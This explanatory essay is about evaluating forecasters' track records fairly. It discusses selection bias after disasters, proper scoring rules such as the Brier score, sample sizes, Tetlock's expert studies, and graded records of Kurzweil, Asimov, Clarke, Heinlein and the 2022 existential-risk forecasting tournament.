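Anecdotes from the 1970s can support a story of either cooling or warming. In 1975 The New York Times ran one headline about major cooling that might be ahead and another about a warming trend. The book *Hothouse Earth* came out that year, and *The Cooling* followed in 1976. In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) explain the attention to cooling partly by reporters' need for a "news peg", a recent event to hang a story on, which the cold weather of the 1970s provided.

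Peterson and colleagues surveyed the scientific papers from 1965 to 1979. They searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal Nature and the journal library JSTOR for terms such as "global cooling" and "global warming". They also followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the subject. Seven papers supported cooling, 44 predicted warming and 20 were neutral, according to Doyle Rice (2008), in *Study debunks 'global cooling' concern of '70s*.

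Following up references by hand made the sample more complete, but it also means nobody can now reproduce the count exactly with a search engine. Connolley had also spent years rebutting the cooling story, so he was not a neutral judge. But even if all 20 neutral papers were reclassified as cooling papers, warming papers would still outnumber them 44 to 27. A 1977 survey of 24 leading climatologists, taken after a severe American winter, also found that as a group they tended to expect slight warming. Kirtley (2018), in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth*, defends the count against later attempts to revive the cooling story.

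Magazines did publish articles about an ice age, but people who remember them mistakenly treat the coverage as a sample of what scientists thought.

The survey also shows how a forecast's conditions get lost. Homewood says that Rasool, a NASA scientist, forecast a full ice age. Rasool and Schneider wrote in their 1971 paper that a fourfold increase in airborne particles, which "cannot be ruled out", could be enough to trigger one. Their projection was conditional, although their model exaggerated the cooling and critics quickly pointed out flaws.

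### Why judging after a disaster rewards alarm

People remember forecasters selectively, just as they do predictions. After a financial crash or a flood, reporters look for whoever predicted it. A simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on such events can rank the worst one first.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes of a quantity that could represent a river's highest level each year, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. One third of the variance comes from causes that a good forecaster can know in advance, and the rest is luck. The ideal forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. An uninformed forecaster always predicts 0. An extremist knows as much as the ideal forecaster but adds 2.5 to every prediction. Lerch and colleagues measured each forecaster's average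 error, first over all the outcomes and then over roughly the highest 5 per cent.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, top 5 per cent only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's error is nearly four times the ideal forecaster's. Over the extreme outcomes alone, the extremist wins.

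Extreme outcomes usually need luck. The top 5 per cent average about 2.06 on this scale, and about two thirds of that is unforeseeable luck. The ideal forecaster therefore predicted only about 0.69 on average, roughly 1.4 too low, while the extremist predicted about 3.19, roughly 1.1 too high. The extremist seems more accurate here because looking only at high outcomes selects the cases in which luck pushed in the same direction as the extremist's exaggeration.

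The record low of September 2012 similarly made people who had predicted that Arctic ice would disappear within a few years look far-sighted. Scientific American's article appeared within months of that low, before the much icier summer of 2013. Selective recall also favors predictions of cooling if we check them only after an unusually cold winter.

Selecting cases by the forecast avoids the problem. Across all the cases where the ideal forecaster predicted about 1, good and bad luck roughly cancel out, so the outcomes average about 1. The outcomes also average about 1 across all the cases where the extremist predicted about 3.5, which makes the exaggeration obvious.

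Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives an example from a supermarket. A forecaster predicts average sales for thousands of items, and some of them sell nothing on a given day. The forecasts for those items were all too high, because even a slow item sells now and then, so its predicted average is above zero. A manager who checks only the unsold items will conclude that the forecaster is always too optimistic. To test whether that is true, the manager should take all the items with a forecast of, say, two sales and see whether they sold two on average.

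Lerch and colleagues found the same distortion in real data, using four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The most accurate model of growth over the whole period scored worse than a simpler one when the test counted only the weakest tenth of quarters. For inflation, counting only the highest readings produced the absurd result that all four models looked better at predicting a year ahead than at predicting the current quarter.

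The distortion depends on how much luck is involved. When Lerch and colleagues made most of the variation predictable, the ideal forecaster also ranked first when judged only on extreme outcomes. For example, someone who correctly predicts an exceptionally high tide from the positions of the sun and moon deserves the credit.

Where luck matters more, judging people only after disasters gives them a reason to exaggerate. Tichy points out that a forecaster who predicts a financial crisis every year suffers little while the economy does well, and can expect interviews and book sales when a crisis comes. Failing to warn can have far worse consequences. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each. The scientists won their final acquittal in 2015, but any expert who watched the trial would have learned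 that raising a false alarm is safer than failing to warn.

Extreme events are the ones we most need to foresee, so we should care most about who predicts them, but we also have to count the false alarms. A small risk can justify a precaution without being exaggerated, and we need an accurate estimate of the risk to decide which precautions are worth taking.

### What one spectacular hit says about a forecaster

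In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and data from The Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reports on survey data consisting of quarterly forecasts of variables such as interest rates and inflation. Forecasters who did well on the extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall, while those closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate. Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to predict a burst of high inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding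 periods.

The jeans story fits the proposed mechanism. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence will rarely predict one. A forecaster who overreacts to a single striking signal will predict them often and will sometimes be right. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang making this point about "irrational forecasters".

Suppose a crisis occurs in 5 out of 100 quarters. A careful forecaster predicts a crisis twice and is right once, while a bold one predicts a crisis 25 times and is right twice.

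| | Careful | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Crises predicted, out of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of crises foreseen | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Share of warnings that came true | 50 per cent | 8 per cent |

If each kind of forecaster is equally common, two thirds of those who foresaw any given crisis will be bold. Among those who foresaw two crises, the share rises to 80 per cent if the hits are independent. Yet a bold forecaster's next warning has only an 8 per cent chance of being right. Reporters who look for the person who called the last crisis are choosing by outcome. A reader can judge whether to trust that person's next warning by checking how many of their earlier ones came true.

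The conclusion would reverse if careful forecasters could foresee most crises. If they foresaw four out of five, a hit would be twice as likely to come from a careful forecaster as from a bold one. So Denrell and Fang's argument, like the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, applies to events that are hard to predict.

The evidence from the survey is also weaker than the publicity suggests. Denrell's university says that forecasters with a big contrarian win were the worst "over the long term", but the data cover only three years. A critic on the blog Daily Speculations gives the period as mid-2002 to mid-2005 and objects to the short, old sample and to an unfamiliar way of measuring success. The objection to the sample is strong because all 55 forecasters faced the same economy, so their results are not independent tests. Three years contain only a handful of separate surprises, and one unexpected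 rise in inflation could determine who looks skilled. The laboratory experiments and the mathematics give the idea more support, but the safest reading is that one spectacular hit is weak evidence of skill, not proof of incompetence.

### How to draw a fair sample

Anyone who wants to know how well a person or a field predicts needs a sample that doesn't depend on the results. A workable procedure has six steps:

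1. Fix the source, the period and the rule of inclusion before searching. For example: every statement in two named newspapers and one named journal from 2005 to 2015 that gives a date or a probability for the loss of Arctic summer ice.
2. Keep everything that meets the rule, including dull predictions, and search just as hard for those by people on the other side of the debate.
3. Trace each prediction to its originator and count it once, however many people repeated it. Record the relays separately.
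4. Write the resolution criterion for each prediction before looking up what happened.
5. Give the predictions, without names, to at least two people who don't know who made them, and let them grade the outcomes independently.
6. Report every total, including the predictions that are not yet due and those that nobody could grade.

Removing the names won't always work, because many people will recognise a famous quotation. Graders from another field or country may help. Reporting how often the graders disagreed also helps, since frequent disagreement suggests the criteria were too loose.

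Suppose a search turns up 120 statements, of which 20 repeat others. Of the remaining 100, 25 are not yet due and 15 are too vague to grade. Of the other 60, 24 came true and 36 didn't, so 40 per cent of the graded predictions were right. If the 15 vague predictions had been worded clearly and all come true, the figure would be 39 out of 75, or 52 per cent. If they had all failed, it would be 32 per cent. Reporting the 15 lets readers see that range. Selective lists could easily mislead readers even if every entry were accurate, because a critic could publish 30 of the failures and an admirer 20 of the successes.

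Newspapers filter out most dull predictions, so a sample from their archives shows how reliable printed predictions are. This is useful to newspaper readers but may be unfair to scientists. Journals and official assessments are a better source for judging a scientific field. Regular exercises in which everyone submits a forecast before the outcome is known are better still, like the predictions of September ice that research groups make each summer. Fischbeck recommends more of these exercises, covering more climate variables and with stated uncertainties, so that people can learn how far to trust each forecaster.

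## Scoring a forecaster over many predictions

Counting the hits and misses in a fair sample of predictions gives the same score to a forecaster who put the chance of an ice-free summer at 55 per cent and one who put it at 99 per cent. If the ice survives, both were wrong, but the second was much further off.

### How to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

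Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average of the scores for all their forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and again lower is better:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

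| Probability given to an event that didn't happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 75 per cent | 0.5625 | 1.39 |
| 99 per cent | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100 per cent | 1 | infinite |

Statisticians call both scores proper, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. Lerch and colleagues consider this critically important because it encourages honest forecasting. Suppose an event has a 75 per cent chance. A forecaster who says so will average a Brier score of 0.1875, while one who says 90 per cent will average 0.21 and one who says 100 per cent will average 0.25. If the score used the gap itself instead of its square, the honest forecaster would average 0.375 and the one who claimed certainty 0.25, so the score would reward exaggeration.

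The two scores differ most in how they treat near-certainty. A forecaster who calls something impossible and then sees it happen gets an infinite logarithmic score, which no later success can offset. That severity may suit forecasts of catastrophes, but the Brier score is usually safer for old public statements because it depends less on how we convert their wording into a probability. James Anderson said in 2018 that there was practically no chance of any permanent Arctic ice after 2022. If we read "practically no chance" as 1 per cent, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. If we read it as 0.1 per cent, the Brier score barely changes, to 0.998, but the logarithmic score rises to 6.9.

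Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so things given 70 per cent should happen 70 per cent of the time. It isn't enough by itself. Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 30 per cent every time. Another says 10 per cent for 50 of the events, of which 5 happen, and 50 per cent for the other 50, of which 25 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps us tell likely events from unlikely ones. We can see the difference by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

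Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. It is zero for both forecasters. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events were, and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 here. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. It is zero for the first forecaster and 0.04 for the second. Subtracting resolution from uncertainty gives Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.17.

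To find out whether a forecaster beats a baseline forecast, we can calculate a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A negative skill means the forecaster did worse than the baseline. If the first forecaster is the baseline, the second has a skill of 1 − 0.17 ÷ 0.21 = 0.19.

### How many predictions it takes

The 75 per cent that Gore gave in Copenhagen, a figure that Maslowski disowned, scores 0.5625. A forecast of 10 per cent would have scored 0.01, and Gore's skill relative to that forecast is about −55. This large negative number is weak evidence about Gore's forecasting in general, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 75 per cent will score 0.5625 a quarter of the time.

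Suppose someone makes yes-or-no predictions that a coin would get right half the time. We want a test that mistakes a coin for a skilled forecaster no more than 5 per cent of the time, and that recognises a truly skilled one 80 per cent of the time. If the forecaster's true success rate is *p*, the number of independent predictions we need is roughly:

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

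| True success rate | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 55 per cent | about 620 |
| 60 per cent | about 150 |
| 70 per cent | about 37 |
| 80 per cent | about 15 |

A forecaster passes the test by getting at least 24 out of 37 predictions right. With only ten predictions, the pass mark is nine, and someone who is right 70 per cent of the time would have just a 15 per cent chance of reaching it. Calibration is also hard to check with few predictions. If a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 75 per cent chance, we expect 15 to happen, but anything from 12 to 18 would be unremarkable.

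These figures assume that the predictions are independent, and public figures' predictions rarely are. Someone who believed in 2010 that the summer ice was about to collapse might have predicted an ice-free September, a busy polar shipping route, a record low in ice volume and a crash in seal numbers. If the theory is wrong, most of the predictions will fail together. When every pair of predictions has a correlation of *r*, *n* of them carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

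effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten predictions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and ten perfectly correlated predictions are worth only one. Gore's ice deadlines from 2007, 2008 and 2009 all required the ice to vanish within a few years, so they are much closer to one failed test than to three.

### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political experts. Over nearly two decades, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave him about 82,000 probabilities. A typical question had three possible outcomes: no change, more of something, or less of it. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

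Experts forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators had trouble beating a simple rule that extrapolated past rates of change, according to Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Specialists forecasting in their own fields also struggled to outperform experts from other fields, and everyone's accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened.

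Tetlock rejects the harsher popular reading of his book. The Long Now Foundation, for example, describes the pundits we listen to as no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". Losing to a rule based on past rates is much less embarrassing than losing to random guesses, because the rule uses information about how often governments fall or policies change.

According to a list of findings that HuffPost published, popularity increased forecasters' confidence but not their accuracy, so fame is a poor reason to trust a forecast.

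Tetlock also studied how experts defended their misses. Some said the conditions for their prediction had not held, or an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others said the event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that they had made the right mistake by preparing for a serious danger. Any of these defences can be true, but experts used them mostly when they had been wrong, and those who had been right seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong. A fair judge applies a defence to the hits as well and sees how the whole record changes.

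### Forecasts for 25 years

The 2024 paper by Tetlock and colleagues scored some of the old forecasts this way. In 1988 and 1997, 47 forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 34 who took part in 1997 also estimated the chances of secessions and border changes. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. The table gives the average Brier scores.

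| Subject and horizon | "No change" | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule gave every country the frequency with which such changes actually occurred. This was a tough baseline because nobody could have known that frequency in advance, but forecasters still beat it over 25 years. Against "no change", nuclear specialists had a 25-year skill of 0.58 and non-specialists 0.33. When specialists put the chance above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-specialists, so they were not simply raising more alarms. Knowing a lot about borders, however, gave no advantage.

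The evidence for the nuclear specialists' skill is weaker than it looks. Only three countries changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and the first two held their tests in the same month of 1998. Tetlock and colleagues calculated statistical significance from 126 combinations of country and period, but the three periods overlap, so the combinations are not independent tests. They also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The study does show that some experts can forecast some things 25 years ahead, and that this skill may not extend to a related subject.

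They then tested the "almost happened" defence by rescoring everyone as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. If Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded, specialists and non-specialists would still have scored about the same on borders. A nuclear war would have changed the ranking, though. On average, the nuclear specialists had put the chance of one within ten years at 5 per cent, and the non-specialists at 13 per cent. The specialists scored better because no nuclear war occurred. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the non-specialists' 0.73.

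We can't tell from this whether the specialists understood the risk better or were lucky. Even if the true risk of nuclear war had been 5 per cent every year, the world would have had a 28 per cent chance of getting through 25 years without one.

We can check whether a public figure's probabilities for different dates are consistent without waiting for the outcome. If they don't fit together, the forecaster has made a mistake. For example, if an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening in the next five years and the risk stays constant, it should have a 36 per cent chance in ten years and 67 per cent in 25. Most forecasters who started at 10 per cent or more raised their later figures too little. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures.

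### Twenty-six pundits and a coin

Five students at Hamilton College in New York State applied Tetlock's approach to people the public sees every week, according to Hamilton College's *Talking heads or a coin flip*. They graded 472 predictions that 26 columnists, politicians and television commentators made between September 2007 and December 2008. Hamilton College's *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study* reports that nine people did better than a coin toss, two did worse and 14 did neither, which leaves one person unaccounted for. The economist and columnist Paul Krugman scored highest, with 8.2 points on a scale based on how many predictions each person made, got right, got wrong and hedged, according to Sources and Methods' *How Accurate Is Your Pundit?* (2011).

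The study had an average of 18 predictions per person, about half the number needed to recognise someone who is right 70 per cent of the time. Such a person would fail a one-sided test nearly half the time, so some of the 14 people whose results were statistically no different from coin flips may well have been quite good. The law professor Josh Blackman therefore overstated the result when he wrote in *The average prognosticator is no better than a coin flip* (2011) that the study "proves" the old joke that predictions are hard, especially about the future.

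The sample also covers only one presidential election, which the Democrats won, and many of the predictions probably depended on that result. The students found that liberals predicted better than conservatives, even with the political predictions removed. But the remaining predictions concerned the economy and social issues in the same 16 months, which included a financial crisis. Conservatives might have predicted better than liberals in a different 16 months.

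Also, not all 26 people were trying to be accurate. They included Hillary Clinton and her campaign's communications director, whose job involved predicting that she would win. John Kerry, who relayed the 2013 date for an ice-free Arctic, finished in the middle group, but that is almost no help in deciding whether to trust him on sea ice.

The students also found that predictions of the form "if A, then B" were less likely to be accurate. We can't draw a lesson from this without knowing how they graded cases in which A never happened, because counting those as misses would by itself make conditional predictions look less accurate.

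### How accurate was Ray Kurzweil?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published many dated predictions about technology, and several people have graded them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009. He later judged 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to use a five-point scale, from true to false, to grade the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book. In *futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Kurzweil's business partner, Peter Diamandis, had cited as evidence of 86 per cent accuracy.

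| Grader | Predictions | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 | 94 per cent, including "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42 per cent of grades "true" or "weakly true" |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 | 30 per cent of grades "true" or "weakly true" |
| Luu | 59, from a different list | 7 per cent |

Part of the disagreement comes from how people count. Kurzweil and Armstrong both graded the same book's forecasts for 2009, but Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and Armstrong counted 172. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while most local roads would still be conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. If the halves count as two predictions, the passage scores 50 per cent, even though the only interesting one was wrong.

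Commenters on Armstrong's post suggested other reasons. Kurzweil seemed to call a technology "common" once people could buy it, while others expected to see it around them. The volunteers may not have known about the latest products, and Kurzweil may have overestimated how widespread new products were. One commenter thought it unfair to fail a prediction about cheap solar power that was only two or three years late. Another pointed out that a forecaster could make a thousand predictions about computer performance, which would almost certainly all be right or all be wrong.

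Luu took the wording literally, counted near misses as misses, and left out statements too vague to be proved wrong. These rules are consistent, but they make the 7 per cent hard to compare with the volunteers' figures. Adding three debatable predictions as hits would raise it to 7 out of 62, or 11 per cent, but no reasonable way of counting seems likely to bring Kurzweil anywhere near 86 per cent. Self-grading is a common problem. Luu describes another futurist who claimed five hits out of ten, while most commenters on an online forum allowed at most one.

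Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that volunteers called 52 per cent of them flatly false, but still places Kurzweil's overall record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that Karnofsky pooled all the volunteers' grades, 12 per cent of which were "true". When Luu averaged the grades for each prediction instead, only three of the 105 rounded to "true".

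Luu's method is stricter than it sounds, because an average rounds to "true" only if nearly everyone agrees. By the same method, only 32 of the 105 predictions count as false, and 70 fall in between. Of the 34 volunteers, 24 graded every prediction, so the totals are probably not far off, though Luu calls them meaningless because volunteers could skip some. The 12 per cent mostly measures how often a grader says "true", and the 3 per cent how often graders nearly all agree on it.

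A success rate also means little without some measure of how hard the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, because Caplan mostly makes conservative predictions by betting against other people's wild ones. Kurzweil's correct predictions also tended to be safe, such as his prediction that no economic collapse would end growth. Some of his admirers argue for grading bold predictions leniently, which is justified only if some of the correct ones were bold too.

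### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction, because choosing futurists famous for being right would have biased the answer. The research firm Arb Research searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction for predictions about technology, then graded the predictions' outcomes and difficulty. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

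| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the unclear ones | Right, if all unclear ones count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32 per cent | 28 per cent |

The writers differ most on the difficult predictions. Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein 1 right and 16 wrong. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that nobody would have invented time travel.

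Karnofsky concludes that Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's poor, and that the group's was "fine". He had a stake in that answer, because his argument that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history depends on long-range forecasts having some value. He admits that there is no clear benchmark for "fine" and invites readers to judge the examples for themselves.

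Luu did so and thought the graders were too generous. They had marked as right a statement that computers "may well" help human creativity, and a passage made up mostly of questions about computers in sport. Luu would have left both out, because nothing could have proved them wrong. Most of the predictions had no date, so the graders gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 18 difficult predictions about technology had both a definite date and a clear outcome. The three writers got 11 of them right, which is encouraging, but 18 predictions are far too few to establish how good any one writer was.

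Because of hindsight bias, graders may underrate the difficulty of predictions that came true. In 1964 Clarke predicted that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. The graders first rated this prediction as difficult and later lowered their rating, which annoyed Karnofsky. The best protection against hindsight bias is to compare each prediction with what other people were forecasting at the time.

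Even numerical forecasts can be hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4 per cent too high for the total and more than 10 per cent too high for the growth. Whether that counts as correct depends on the margin of error allowed, and nobody set one in advance.

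### Does short-run accuracy show who is right about the long run?

We can't wait until 2100 to find out whose warnings about 2100 were sound. It would help if the people who forecast the next few years best were also the most reliable about the next century.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, including climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The 169 participants were either experts on these threats or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

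Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, though it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

Although the overall scores were equal, the results differed greatly between subjects. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

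| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4 per cent | 9.3 per cent |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5 per cent | 20.1 per cent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

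If we treat each row as a single yes-or-no forecast, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by saying 50 per cent every time. But all four results depended on how fast AI improved, so they count as little more than one large surprise.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. When asked how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, the superforecasters gave a median forecast of 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply have expected faster progress in both fields, which helped them with AI and hurt them with climate technology. They would have looked better in a tournament with more questions about AI and fewer about climate technology.

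The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks. Similarly, nuclear specialists in the study by Tetlock and colleagues put the risk of war over 100 years at 40 per cent, close to the non-specialists' 42 per cent, although they gave lower risks than non-specialists over 10 and 25 years.

A short-run question can still help settle a long-run dispute if the two sides answer it differently. The worried and the unworried gave similar answers to many of the tournament's questions, so those questions couldn't show which group was right. Similarly, someone could predict next September's sea ice extent very well and still be wrong about the 2040s.

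Even when the two sides disagree on a question, only one of the possible outcomes may be informative. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If it happens, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91).

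### A checklist for a public figure's record

1. Count the independent predictions that somebody could grade. With fewer than about 40, we usually can't tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, so it is better to examine the evidence for the particular prediction. Several predictions that rest on one theory count as little more than one.
2. Report the share of claims that were too vague or undated to grade. If it is large, the score describes only a small part of what the person tells the public.
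3. Rate how difficult each prediction was, using what others expected at the time. Look separately at the bold predictions, because safe ones can hide a poor record.
4. Compare the score with "no change" and "the past trend continues". Even professionals often fail to beat these rules.
5. Look for errors that the person admitted, and what changed afterwards. Gore's office corrected "completely ice-free" within two days. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famine in the 1970s. As Luu recounts, Ehrlich later changed this to "1970s and 1980s", and eventually denied having made predictions at all.
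6. Record whether the person was the originator or a relay, since only an originator's score measures forecasting skill.
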